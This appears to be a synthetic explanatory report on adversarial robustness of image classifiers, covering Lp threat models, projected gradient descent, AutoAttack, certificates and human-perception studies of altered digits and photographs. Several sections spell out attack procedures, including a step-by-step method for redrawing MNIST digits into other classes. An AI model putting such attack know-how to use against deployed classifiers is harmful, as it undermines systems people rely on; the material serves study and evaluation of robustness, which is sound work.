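# Adversarial robustness scores and human perception: why a model can pass the test and still not see as people do

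## What robustness tests measure and what people hold constant

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital image to one class from a fixed list, such as "cat" or "truck". Nearly all classifiers today are neural networks. Small, deliberate changes to an image can make a classifier return the wrong class even when a person sees no difference. *Adversarial Examples*, a survey of the early work (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018), dates the name "adversarial example" for such altered images to around 2014. Researchers have since built hundreds of classifiers to withstand these changes and rank them by robust accuracy. That score depends on a measure of distance between images that takes no account of what the images show. Human vision also tolerates changes, but of other kinds, so comparing it with a classifier's robustness requires exact terms for both.

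### Measuring a change in pixels

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. A grey image has one value per pixel and a colour image has three (red, green and blue), usually on a scale from 0 for dark to 1 for full brightness. Take an image of three grey pixels, x = (0.2, 0.5, 0.9), and an altered copy, x′ = (0.2, 0.8, 0.5). The difference between them is (0, 0.3, −0.4). Nearly all the literature measures the size of such a difference with one of three Lp norms:

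- L0 counts the pixels that changed, here 2.
- L2 is the ordinary Euclidean length, here √(0.3² + 0.4²) = 0.5.
- L∞ is the largest change to any single pixel, here 0.4.

For p ≥ 1, the Lp norm of a difference d is (Σ|dᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p). L∞ is the limit of that formula as p grows, while L0 counts the nonzero entries of d and is called a norm only by convention. A bound on L0 lets a few pixels change from black to white, whereas a bound on L∞ lets every pixel change at once, but only slightly.

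A threat model is the set of changes that an attacker may make to an image in a test. Most published tests allow any change that keeps the image within an Lp ball of radius ε around the original, which contains every image whose Lp distance from the original is at most ε.

Three datasets recur in this work, each with a customary L∞ radius. MNIST consists of small grey scans of handwritten digits. Its radius is 0.3, so every pixel may change by up to 30% of the full range. CIFAR-10 consists of colour photographs in ten classes, each 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values), and its radius is 8/255. Image files store each value as one of 256 levels, so a radius of 8/255 allows a change of up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. ImageNet, in its usual version, consists of larger photographs in 1,000 classes. Each has 150,528 values at the common input size, and the radius is 4/255.

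Radii in different norms are not directly comparable. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by the full 8/255 produces an image about 1.74 from the original in L2 distance, more than three times the radius of 0.5 usually used for L2 tests on these images.

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly under every allowed change. It cannot exceed ordinary accuracy, because the allowed changes include leaving the image as it is.

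### Searching the ball, and training on what turns up

Nobody can try every image in a ball. For Lp balls the exact calculation is NP-hard even for a network with a single layer, which in practice puts it out of reach for large models. Researchers therefore search for a damaging change, most often with projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made this the standard method. It needs a loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse, and for the L∞ norm it runs as follows:

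1. Start from the original image plus a random change inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels, which gives for each pixel the direction that makes the model's answer worse.
3. Move every pixel by a fixed step α in that direction.
4. Project back: pull any pixel that has gone further than ε from its original value, or outside the range 0 to 1, to the nearest permitted value.
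5. Repeat from the second step, for a set number of rounds.

Suppose the search starts at the three-pixel image x above, with a radius of 0.1 and a step of 0.04, and the gradient is positive for the first and third pixels and negative for the second in every round. After two rounds the image is (0.28, 0.42, 0.98). A third step would give (0.32, 0.38, 1.02), which the projection moves back to (0.30, 0.40, 1.00), a corner of the ball.

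Adversarial training puts this search inside the training loop. Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a minimum over models of a maximum over allowed changes:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, S for the allowed changes, L for the loss, y for the correct class of image x, and E for the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attack, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked images instead of the originals. Each attacked image keeps the label y of the image it came from, and nobody checks whether that label still fits.

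Mądry and colleagues used 40 steps of 0.01 for MNIST and seven steps of two levels each for CIFAR-10. Both were enough to get from the centre of the ball to its edge. An ordinarily trained MNIST network's accuracy fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under an attack of one gradient step. Their adversarially trained network was still 89.3% accurate under the strongest attack they ran.

### Why the published score is a ceiling

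An attack can miss adversarial examples that exist. The same adversarially trained MNIST network scored 93.2% against 40 attack steps from one random start, and 89.3% against 100 steps from 20 starts. Robust accuracy estimated by attack is therefore an upper bound on the true figure, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) also point out in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. A stronger attack that nobody has yet devised could lower the estimate.

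A model's measured robustness can be much higher than its true robustness. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced part of this gap to projected gradient descent, a standard attack. Its fixed step size is often a poor choice. Also, when a network puts almost all its probability on the correct class, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, so the search has no direction to follow. When they divided one published defence's output scores by a constant, which doesn't change any of its decisions, the attack began to work.

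Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images the model still classifies correctly after the previous ones. Two are versions of projected gradient descent that adjust their own step size, and one of these uses a loss that stays the same when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third looks for the smallest change to the image that changes the model's answer, and the fourth uses no gradients. Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers and lowered the measured robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than 10%.

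*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack, in which the attacker has full knowledge of the model. It excludes some designs, such as classifiers that use randomness, because these tend to defeat the attack without being robust. On its CIFAR-10 list for L∞ changes of up to 8/255, an ordinarily trained network has 94.78% accuracy on unaltered images and 0.0% under attack. The top entry, from 2024, has 93.68% and 73.71%.

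Even on this leaderboard, a model's score depends on the attack. The second-placed model, MeanSparse, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack but 73.10% under an attack adapted to its design, and the leaderboard ranks it by the lower number. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, uses the AutoAttack figure and so names MeanSparse the most robust model on that list. Bunzel mainly studies how much accuracy robust models lose on unaltered images. Compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture, they lose on average 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, both under L∞. The ImageNet comparisons all use the same architecture, but many of the CIFAR-10 comparisons use a related one because no figure exists for the exact match.

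A certificate is a mathematical proof that no change within the ball alters the model's answer for a given image. The share of test images with both a correct answer and such a proof is a lower bound on robust accuracy. One small network on the CIFAR-10 list has a proven robust accuracy of 32.24% and scores 32.64% under attack, so the true value lies between them, though its accuracy on unaltered images is only 44.73%. For larger images, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to many copies of an image and use the class that the network returns most often. They certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet within an L2 radius of 0.5. A change of that size, spread evenly over all 150,528 values in an image, shifts each value by about a third of one brightness level.

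A certificate rules out undiscovered attacks inside the perturbation ball, but it covers only the model's answer, not how people would label the images there.

### What people hold constant

Someone who recognises a cat in a photograph will still recognise it if the cat is further to the left, the light is dimmer, the focus is a little soft, or a drawing replaces the photograph. Researchers assume some of this stability in their work. Serban and colleagues write that changing the brightness of all test images should cause no errors, and they treat shifts and rotations as variation within a class. Croce and colleagues keep a separate leaderboard for common corruptions such as blur and noise, reasoning that these should not change a classifier's decision either. That leaderboard reports average accuracy over types and strengths of corruption, with no attacker looking for the worst case, and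 this average does not count towards robust accuracy.

Many of these changes are far outside the usual balls. Brightening a CIFAR-10 photograph by 20 levels moves it two and a half times the permitted L∞ distance. Shifting it sideways by one pixel can move it much further, because every pixel along a sharp edge jumps from light to dark.

People see an object as something else when its defining parts change, however few pixels that takes. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) shows an MNIST digit that turns from a 3 into a 5 when 20 pixels change.

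### Two ways to be wrong

A classifier can fail either by changing its answer when the answer should stay the same or by keeping it when it should change. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) drew this distinction for images inside an Lp ball, and this report uses the formulation by Tramèr and colleagues.

Here f(x) is the model's answer and O(x) is the human label, the class that people give the image. Tramèr and colleagues call the source of these labels the oracle, which can return "no class" for an image that nobody could label. In their experiments, a panel of people serves as the oracle, and a new label counts when more than 70% of the panel agree on it. The original image x is one that the model classifies correctly, so f(x) = O(x) = y, and x* is an altered image within distance ε of x.

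- x* is a sensitivity-based adversarial example if f(x*) ≠ f(x).
- x* is an invariance-based adversarial example if f(x*) = f(x) while O(x*) ≠ O(x), and O(x*) is a real class.

The invariance case needs a distance limit because, without one, an attacker could take a picture of an 8 and present as its "altered version" any picture of a different digit that the model mistakes for an 8.

The formal condition for a sensitivity-based example does not include O(x*), the human label of the altered image x*. Tramèr and colleagues state separately, below the condition, their assumption that no change within ε alters this label. The standard test also omits O(x*), because it compares the model's label, f(x*), only with y, the label of the original image. Four outcomes are possible, since f(x*) and O(x*) can each match y or differ from it.

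| | Model keeps its answer | Model changes its answer |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep their label** | Right, and the test counts it as right | Sensitivity-based error, and the test counts it as an error |
| **People see another class** | Invariance-based error, but the test counts it as right | Right if the model switches to the new class, but the test counts it as an error |

The test scores the top row correctly but the bottom row backwards. Under a threat model that allows 20 changed pixels, a model that still answers "3" for the altered digit passes, and one that answers "5" fails. Adversarial training has the same defect because it labels every image that the attack produces from a 3 as a 3.

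### The assumption about labels

The bottom row matters only if some image inside the ball belongs in it. Croce and colleagues say they use radii from the literature, chosen so that "the true label should stay the same" throughout the ball. They also call robustness to small Lp changes necessary but not sufficient. Carlini and Wagner (2016), who helped establish these methods, wrote in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no distance metric perfectly measures human perception of similarity, and they left the search for a good one to others.

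Robustness tests rely on the assumption that people would give an image the same label after any change the test allows. Tramèr and colleagues make this assumption checkable by defining ε*(x), the size of the smallest change that gives image x a different human label. In a test of radius ε, the assumption holds for x only if ε is below ε*(x). But ε*(x) differs from image to image, and a test uses one radius for all of them.

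The assumption must fail once the allowed change is large enough. If every pixel may move by 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same uniform grey, as Mądry and colleagues observe, and no classifier can then be right about all of them. The CIFAR-10 and ImageNet radii are a small fraction of 0.5, but the MNIST radius of 0.3 is more than half of it. Mądry and colleagues also tested their MNIST network against L2 changes of size 4.5 and remarked that changes of that size could confuse even a person. The L∞ ball of radius 0.3 around an MNIST digit extends to an L2 distance of 8.4. Much of what lies at that distance is harmless speckle, so the distance alone doesn't show whether the ball also contains images that people would read as other digits. Finding out requires constructing such images and asking people what they see.

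## Pixel distance compared with people's judgements of similarity

In a robustness test, whether a change to an image is allowed depends only on its Lp size. This rule matches human judgement only if every change that leaves the object the same is smaller than every change that turns it into something else. A single handwritten digit is enough to show that L0, L2 and L∞ all fail this condition.

### Three changes to one digit

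In a 28-by-28-pixel scan of a digit, with background pixels at 0 and ink pixels at 1, redrawing a stroke by flipping 20 pixels can turn a 3 into a 5. Raising 650 background pixels from 0 to 0.2 puts a grey haze behind the digit but leaves it the same digit. Moving the whole digit one pixel to the side also leaves it the same digit, yet changes at least 40 pixels if the digit is 20 rows tall, because each row with ink gains at least one ink pixel on one side and loses at least one on the other.

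| Change | Digit people read | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 pixels flipped | Can change | 20 | √20 ≈ 4.5 | 1.0 |
| 650 background pixels lightened by 0.2 | Same | 650 | 0.2 × √650 ≈ 5.1 | 0.2 |
| Whole digit moved by one pixel | Same | At least 40 | At least √40 ≈ 6.3 | 1.0 |

L0 and L2 rank the redrawn stroke as the smallest of the three edits, even though it is the only one that can change the digit. L∞ correctly ranks the haze below the stroke, but it gives the one-pixel move the same size as the stroke. An L∞ ball needs a radius of 1.0 to contain the move, and a ball of that radius contains every possible image. Each norm therefore gets at least one pair of edits wrong, whatever radius is chosen.

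Real scans give a similar result. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, Goodfellow (2018) looked for the closest pairs of different digits in MNIST, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s. In L2, the closest pair was a 4 and a 9 at a distance of 2.83. Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel moved a 4 further, by 4.8, but it was still a 4. In L∞, the closest pair was 0.76 apart and the noise measured only 0.3. Goodfellow recommends L∞ over L2 for images partly because a cap on each pixel stops an attacker from concentrating the whole change on erasing or drawing one stroke. The comparison covers only digits in the dataset, so other possible images of different digits might be closer.

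Tramèr and colleagues made two altered copies of an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. One has a pineapple in place of the bird, and the other has random noise over the whole picture. Both are at an L2 distance of 19 from the original. A classifier that labels every image within that distance a goldfinch will mislabel the pineapple. A test with a smaller radius doesn't check whether the classifier can ignore the noise. The same problem should arise in any dataset with small objects, since covering a small object takes only a small L2 change.

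Tramèr and colleagues describe the noise as imperceptible, which is probably too strong. At the common ImageNet input size, an L2 change of 19 works out at about 12 brightness levels per value, enough for many viewers to see some grain, though the bird would still be easy to recognise. The distance is also 38 times the L2 radius of 0.5 at which Cohen and colleagues certified their ImageNet classifier. The pair therefore shows that L2 can rank photographs in the wrong order of similarity, but not that the L2 balls used in published tests contain images of a different object, such as the pineapple. For L∞, Tramèr and colleagues cite earlier work in which a pattern of at most 16/255 per value made a cat look like a shower curtain, another ImageNet class. Random noise of the same L∞ size has no such effect.

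### Whether people still name the same object

In *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples*, Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) split the assumption behind norm balls into two claims. The first is that a small pixel distance is necessary for similarity, so any two images that look alike must be close in pixel distance, and the second is that it is sufficient, so any two images that close must look alike.

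Slightly rotated and shifted pictures show that a small pixel distance isn't necessary for two images to look similar to people. In two CIFAR-10-sized examples, a dog and a horse were still easy to recognise after the change, but a network classified them as a cat and a truck. Each picture differed from its original in at least 3,010 of 3,072 values, with an L2 distance of at least 15.83 and an L∞ distance of at least 0.87.

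To test sufficiency, Sharif and colleagues recruited 399 people in the United States online and ran one study per norm. Each participant labelled 25 small images, choosing from ten classes. Each saw only one kind of image: originals, adversarial examples meant to mislead only the network, or altered images meant to mislead people as well. The researchers reasoned that if separate groups disagree about what two images show, the images cannot look alike. The percentages below are the average share of answers that matched the original label.

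| Norm and dataset | Size of change | Originals | Meant to mislead the network | Meant to mislead people too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0, MNIST | Just under 5% of pixels on average | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| L2, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| L∞, CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 91% | 79% | 36% |

The L0 result is the clearest. A member of the team redrew 75 digits by hand in a photo editor, changing about 35 pixels in each. For each one, no more than half of the participants chose the original digit. Participants were also sure of their answers, with an average confidence of 4.19 out of 5 compared with 4.47 for the originals, so they evidently saw a different digit.

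For CIFAR-10, an algorithm produced two sets of altered images at the same distance from the originals, steering one towards high structural similarity with them and the other towards low. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the brightness, contrast and local structure of two images. Participants who saw the low-similarity images made many more mistakes, but their confidence also dropped to about 3. Many of these images probably don't count as invariance-based adversarial examples, because they had become hard to recognise without coming to look like something else.

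Sharif and colleagues tested larger distances than are now usual for CIFAR-10. Their L2 distance of 6 is twelve times the usual radius, and they chose it themselves because they found no published limit for what people fail to notice. Their L∞ distance of 0.1 came from earlier research and is about three times today's 8/255. They accept that changes within smaller thresholds might not fool anyone. Their CIFAR-10 studies are therefore evidence against using the larger distances to measure perceived similarity, but they don't settle whether the current ones are suitable.

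### When people first notice a change

People notice that a photograph has changed long before the change is large enough to make them label it differently. In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) measured the smallest change people notice, which psychologists call the just-noticeable difference. This threshold is the relevant one if an attacker has to get an image past a human inspector.

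The experiment used three ImageNet photographs, of a panda, a macaw and a cat, and ten patterns of change for each. Participants saw the original, then used the arrow keys to strengthen a pattern step by step until the picture first looked different. Of the 68 people enrolled online, the analysis includes only the 42 who passed all four attention checks.

Eight of the patterns allowed a test of all the norms at once. In these, the program moved s chosen colour values by the same amount a, raising dark values and lowering bright ones. The size of the change in any Lp norm with p above 0 is then

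(s · aᵖ)^(1/p) = a · s^(1/p)

so for a fixed s it depends only on a. If any of these norms matched perception, two patterns that alter the same number of values in the same photograph would become noticeable at the same strength. They didn't. On the cat, participants noticed 288 altered red values at a median of 62 levels when the values were scattered at random, and at 37 levels when they were around the eyes. On the panda, 288 scattered red values took a median of 57.5 levels, but the same number of values concentrated in all three colours of 96 pixels took only 31. L0 fails more simply, because the patterns became noticeable at widely different pixel counts, each at its own strength.

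Wider changes were not always easier to see, either. Participants noticed a change to a square in the middle of the panda photograph at a median of 6 levels, but a change to the entire photograph at 9.5. At equal strength, the two changes are the same size under L∞, and the whole-image change is larger under every other norm. Sen and colleagues suspect that the square's visible border made it easier to notice.

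SSIM, earth mover's distance and a deep embedding also failed as alternatives to pixel norms. Earth mover's distance is the least shifting needed to turn one image's distribution of brightness values into the other's. The embedding is the list of 2,048 numbers in the last hidden layer of the classifier Inception V3. On the macaw, the median embedding distance when people noticed the change was 1.8 for scattered red values and 13.6 for an adversarial pattern. Part of that gap arises because the adversarial pattern was an attack on Inception V3 itself. These results don't cover distances that researchers have since fitted to human judgements, such as LPIPS.

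To find which measure best tracked visibility, Sen and colleagues compared how much each one varied across all the just-noticeable images, after adjusting for scale. The least variable, though it still varied considerably, was the L3 norm, (Σ|dᵢ|³)^(1/3), which is not one of the three in common use. The study used only three photographs, so this ranking could easily change. The finding that equal norms do not mean equal visibility is much safer, since a few clear counterexamples are enough to establish it.

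They also looked at why researchers used pixel norms. Of the 32 papers they surveyed, 27 measured attacks this way, each with more than 100 citations. About 20% of the 27 assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception, half used them because other papers did, and the rest gave no justification. The practice has continued despite the criticism. *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes pixel norms as widespread and their relation to perception as "not straightforward".

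### Tests at the radii now in use

More recent experiments use changes closer to those in current robustness tests. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, Redgrave and Czajka (2025) showed 330 people bird photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and asked whether each had been altered. Each participant saw ten photographs in five versions, the original and four attacked copies with L∞ radii of 1, 2, 4 and 8/255. People almost always missed the attacks at 1/255, but recognised most images at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255 as altered. Four fifths of the images were altered, but participants cannot simply have said "altered" every time, because they rarely said it at 1/255.

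Another attack can produce a very different result at the same radius. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (2026) tests attacks on models that answer questions about images. Participants identified only 27.4% of the images altered by its own method at a radius of 8 levels, even though they knew that some images had been changed. In a second study, ten people saw 40 images, ten from each of four attack methods, all with a radius of 16 levels. They had to pick the 20 that looked most altered. They picked 84% of the images from one method, 54% from another, and about 30% from each of the other two. Because everyone had to choose exactly half, these figures rank the methods but do not measure how often people would notice the changes unprompted. The ranking still shows that an L∞ limit does not determine how visible a change is.

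Neither experiment tested whether people could still identify what the pictures showed, and people can recognise a bird in a visibly grainy picture. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) examines attacks within 8/255 on a classifier that combines its readings of an image at several resolutions. Some of the attacks that changed the model's answer also changed what people saw. Like the model, human observers overwhelmingly took one altered house for a road and consistently took an altered sea for a mountain. The paper says this happened "not infrequently", which is not a measured rate. The standard test would count the model as wrong on both images, even though it gave the same answers as the people looking at them.

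### The case against a fixed bound

Borji (2022), in *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?*, argues that the field should relax the bound on changes altogether. One of his reasons is the mismatch between norms and perception. Another is that someone who tampers with a traffic sign, or submits a photograph to an automated face check, does not need to hide the change if nobody is watching, and a mistake does the same harm whether or not the change was visible.

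Borji's main complaint is that a norm-bounded test scores a model only on changes too small to see. People's accuracy stays high well into the range of visible changes and falls only as the changes get stronger. Borji believes that this kind of test has kept researchers patching existing kinds of network when they should be looking for new ones that also withstand rotation, blur, shadow and partial covering. He presents this as a personal view and reports no experiment of his own to support it.

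In place of the bound he proposes a wider definition. Here f is again the model's answer and O the true label, which Borji would take from human experts. An altered image x′ is adversarial for a correctly classified image x if

O(x′) = O(x) and f(x′) ≠ O(x)

with no limit on distance. Borji says that this includes the standard definition as a special case, but that is true only if every image in the ball keeps its label. Unlike the standard definition, Borji's doesn't penalise a model for following a real change of class. It still misses a model that keeps its old answer after such a change, which only a broader condition that he also mentions, f(x′) ≠ O(x′), would catch.

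### The norm ball as a minimum requirement

Borji's definition requires a true label for every altered image, and an attack may generate millions of them. Having people label them all is slow and expensive, so researchers copy the label from the nearest image that already has one. This makes the test cheap and automatic, with clear rules, and Goodfellow had already defended norm balls for this reason. He doesn't think the changes need to be invisible. He would prefer to test every possible image, and wants the ball's radius to be as large as possible without changing the image's true class.

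The best reply to Borji builds on the view of Croce and colleagues that robustness to small Lp changes is necessary but not sufficient. If a norm ball is so small that nobody would relabel any image in it, a model that changes its answer inside the ball is wrong by Borji's definition as well as the standard one. A single image in the ball that changes the model's answer proves the failure without a panel of viewers, and a certificate can prove that no such image exists. Nobody can offer a comparable proof for all the images that people would call the same, because nobody has an exact description of that set. The behavioural studies don't undermine this argument. They show that norm balls leave out many harmless changes and sometimes include harmful ones, but not that a model may safely fail on tiny changes.

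If robustness to small changes is only a minimum requirement, a high score is no evidence that a model sees as people do, and a higher score need not mean that it has come closer. Goodfellow calls the norm ball a "toy game" that is irrelevant to most practical purposes. He had hoped that some simple method would do well both at this game and on images that are harder to label. Instead, the best results came from training directly on the quantity being scored, and the resulting defences failed outside the norm ball they were trained on. For example, Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network withstood L∞ attacks but not attacks limited by L1, the total size of all the pixel changes.

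Requiring robustness throughout a ball makes sense only if every image in the ball keeps its label, so the requirement can't be justified for large radii. This conflicts with Goodfellow's wish to cover as many images as possible. Even at a radius of 8/255, the ball around an image of a house can include one that people see as a road. At 0.1, participants in Sharif and colleagues' study gave the wrong label 64% of the time when shown CIFAR-10 images designed to mislead them.

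The closest pair of different digits that Goodfellow found in MNIST is 0.76 apart, so their midpoint is 0.38 from each. At a radius of 0.38 or more, a model would have to give two different answers for that midpoint image to pass the test on both digits. The customary radius of 0.3 avoids this contradiction for the digits he compared. But an image can look like a different digit well before it reaches the midpoint, and a model would still have to give the original answer to pass.

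## Handwritten digits that change class inside the permitted ball

The ball of radius 0.3 around an MNIST digit could contain an image that is not in the dataset and that people read as another digit. Five researchers built such images and showed them to people. They presented a short version of the study, with Jacobsen as first author, at a workshop in 2019 and published the full version, with Tramèr as first author, in 2020.

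Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues had raised the suspicion behind the study slightly earlier. In *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (2018), they reported that one can replace the class-specific content of almost any MNIST or ImageNet image without changing a network's hidden activations, the numbers it computes on the way to an answer. In the later study, the team looked for such failures inside norm balls and tested whether robustness training makes them more common.

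### Why every radius goes wrong

The formal argument starts from ε*(x), the smallest label-changing distance. Written out, it is

ε*(x) = min { ‖Δ‖ : O(x + Δ) is a real class other than y }

Here Δ is the change to the image, ‖Δ‖ is its size in the chosen norm, O is the human label, and y is the class of the unaltered image. A change does not count if nobody can label the resulting image.

Tramèr and colleagues call a distance aligned with human labels if every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. The L0 norm fails this condition because redrawing a 3 as a 5 can require changing only 20 pixels, while moving the 3 sideways requires changing at least 40.

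Suppose the smallest change that gives this 3 a new label is 20 pixels, so ε* = 20, and the sideways move changes exactly 40. With a training radius of 19, the shifted 3 lies outside the ball, so the model can still misclassify it, which is harmful sensitivity. Covering the shifted 3 takes a radius of 40, but a model that meets the training requirement at that radius must also classify the redrawn 5 as a 3, which is harmful invariance. A model trained with a radius below ε* may still classify the shifted 3 correctly, whereas any model that answers "3" throughout a ball with a radius above ε* is certain to be wrong about the redrawn digit.

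A better distance would remove the dilemma, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a fully aligned one is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. The proof turns each into the other. Given an aligned distance, a perfect digit classifier takes three steps:

1. Store one labelled example of each class, ten in all.
2. Measure the distance from a new image to each of the ten.
3. Return the class of the nearest example.

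If the new image is a 7, alignment means that every 7 is nearer to it than any other digit is. The stored 7 is therefore the nearest of the ten, and the answer is right. Conversely, a perfect classifier can be used to define an aligned distance, which is 0 between two images the classifier puts in the same class and 1 otherwise. Every image is then nearer to everything in its class than to anything outside it.

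Alignment is a much stricter condition than a robustness test needs, though. It requires a badly written 7 to be nearer to every other possible 7 than to any possible 1, while the test needs only a ball around each test image in which nobody would change the label. The lemma rules out a perfect distance as a shortcut, but learned distances could still do better than pixel norms.

### Robust by ignoring part of the image

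A classifier that labels every image "3" is perfectly robust, since no change to the image can alter its output, but it is useless. Jacobsen gives a more realistic example of the same fault, in which a digit classifier first rounds every pixel to pure black or pure white, with the cut at 0.5. Most MNIST pixels are already close to 0 or 1, so the rounding reduces accuracy only slightly, and a change of less than 0.5 seldom pushes a pixel across the cut. The classifier is therefore highly robust in L∞, but it also loses every faint stroke. If someone adds strokes of brightness 0.45 to a 1 until people read it as a 4, the rounding deletes them, and the network receives the same picture as before.

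High accuracy on test data doesn't protect against this. In Jacobsen's second example, two classes of points lie on concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.3 in 500 dimensions. The classifier measures a point's distance from the centre but ignores 10 of the coordinates. It classifies nearly 100% of random test points correctly, because those ten coordinates contribute very little to the distance.

An attacker can move a point from the inner sphere to the outer one by increasing only the ten coordinates that the classifier ignores. This changes the true class without changing the classifier's answer, and for a typical point it takes a change of about 0.7. From the outer sphere, only the opposite attack works. The attacker shrinks the coordinates that the classifier uses and enlarges the others, which changes the answer but keeps the point on its sphere. A tester who looked only for this kind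 of sensitivity, and drew most test points from the inner sphere, would find almost nothing wrong with the classifier.

### Turning an 8 into a 3

For real digits the true class depends on what people see, so the team needed images that might plausibly change it. Their automated attack for L0 starts from a test image, an 8 for example, and searches the training set for help:

1. Collect the training digits of every other class, after removing the 20% that look least typical.
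2. Rotate each by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, slant it by up to 20% and resize it by up to 50%. The team assumed that such changes leave a digit's class alone.
3. Keep the transformed digit that differs from the 8 in the fewest pixels. In the team's own illustration this is a 3 that lies almost exactly over the 8.
4. Mark the pixels where the two differ by more than half the brightness range, and group these into clusters.
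5. Apply every possible combination of clusters to the original 8. Three clusters give eight candidates.
6. Score the candidates with a generative model, a network trained to produce digits of a given class, and use the scores to pick one that looks like the new digit.

In the illustration, only one of the three clusters matters. The other two make the result look more like that particular 3. Dropping such unnecessary clusters halved the number of changed pixels on average. Successful images differed from their originals in an average of 25.9 pixels, about 3% of the picture.

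The L∞ attack is simpler. The team chose a suitable target class, such as a 7 or a 4 for an original 1, found the nearest aligned digit of that class, and moved every pixel towards it by as much as the radius allowed. Because they considered this attack less refined than the one for L0, one team member also altered 50 test digits by hand, in an image editor that enforced the limit.

None of these methods consults a classifier. The team could test every model on the same images, which mattered because human labels are expensive.

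### What 40 people read

Each of 40 evaluators classified 100 digits, half of them altered. Everyone gave the same label to 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. An altered image counted as a success when 70% of the evaluators agreed on the same new label.

| Altered images | Share with a new human label |
|---|---|
| L0, automated | 55% |
| L∞ at 0.3, automated | 21% |
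| L∞ at 0.3, handmade | 26% |
| L∞ at 0.4, automated | 37% |
| L∞ at 0.4, handmade | 88% |

The first two figures probably don't follow the 70% rule. Tramèr and colleagues report that 55 of the 100 L0 images received a new label, 34 kept the old one and 18 had no agreed label, which adds up to 107. Jacobsen's account of the same experiment gives 48, 34 and 18, which adds up to 100, and only 14 new labels for L∞ at 0.3. The higher numbers most likely count every image for which a new label was the most common answer, a looser rule that the team used when choosing images for testing models. Even by the stricter count, people saw a different digit in almost half of the L0 images.

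The L∞ results depend heavily on the radius. At the usual 0.3, even an author deliberately trying to change the digit succeeded only about a quarter of the time, but at 0.4 the author nearly always succeeded. Contrast may explain much of the jump. At 0.3, an old stroke can fade from a brightness of 1 to 0.7 and a new one can reach 0.3, so the old stroke still stands out. At 0.4, they can reach 0.6 and 0.4, so the new stroke is much easier to see as part of the digit. Some pairs of digits were also easier to turn into each other than others.

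An author's drawings are a fair test because robust accuracy is meant to cover the worst change an attacker can make, and the attacker may be a skilled person with an image editor. The evaluators, not the author, decided whether the digit had changed. The small number of judgements per image is a bigger worry. If the 40 evaluators covered all the altered images between them, each image received about six judgements on average, so one person's answer could decide whether it passed the 70% mark.

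### What the classifiers answered

The team then gave the relabelled images to several published classifiers and counted how often each returned the new human label. One was a standard ResNet-18 with no defence. The others were robust models, one of which uses a sparse Fourier transform to withstand changes to a few pixels. ABS ("analysis by synthesis") learns a generative model of each digit and picks the digit whose model best accounts for the image. Binary-ABS does the same after rounding pixels to black or white. Mądry and colleagues' network was adversarially trained at an L∞ radius of 0.3. The table omits cases where the changes to the images exceed the limit claimed for a defence.

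| Relabelled images | Ordinary network | Sparse Fourier | ABS | Binary-ABS | Adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 80% | 38% | 58% | 47% | – |
| L∞ at 0.3 | 33% | – | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| L∞ at 0.4 | 51% | – | 18% | 8% | – |

Every robust model agreed with people less often than the ordinary network did. The adversarially trained network has a robust accuracy of 92% on the standard test at radius 0.3, but it gave the new human label for none of the relabelled images at that radius. Binary-ABS scores 77% on the same test and also got none of these images right. Its failure closely matches the rounding example, because a new stroke of brightness 0.3 disappears before the image reaches the classifier itself.

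The table gives weaker support to the stronger claim that each gain in robustness reduces agreement with people. Binary-ABS has higher L0 robust accuracy than the sparse Fourier model (63% against 45%), yet it agreed with people more often. ABS is barely robust in L∞, with 8% robust accuracy at radius 0.3, but it still agreed with people less often than the ordinary network.

The samples are also small. The row for L∞ at 0.3 is based on about 21 images, so the ordinary network's 33% is seven of them, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 15% to 57%. A result of seven against none is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the true gap could be much larger or smaller.

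A more serious problem is the choice of baseline. In Jacobsen's 2019 results, the undefended model agreed with people on only 54% of the relabelled L0 images and none of the L∞ ones. ABS did slightly better on L0, at 58%, and no model could have scored lower than the undefended one on L∞. The 2019 paper already concluded that robust classifiers are more vulnerable, but its evidence came from two models on one attack. The 2020 comparison is much more convincing, partly because its baseline performs better.

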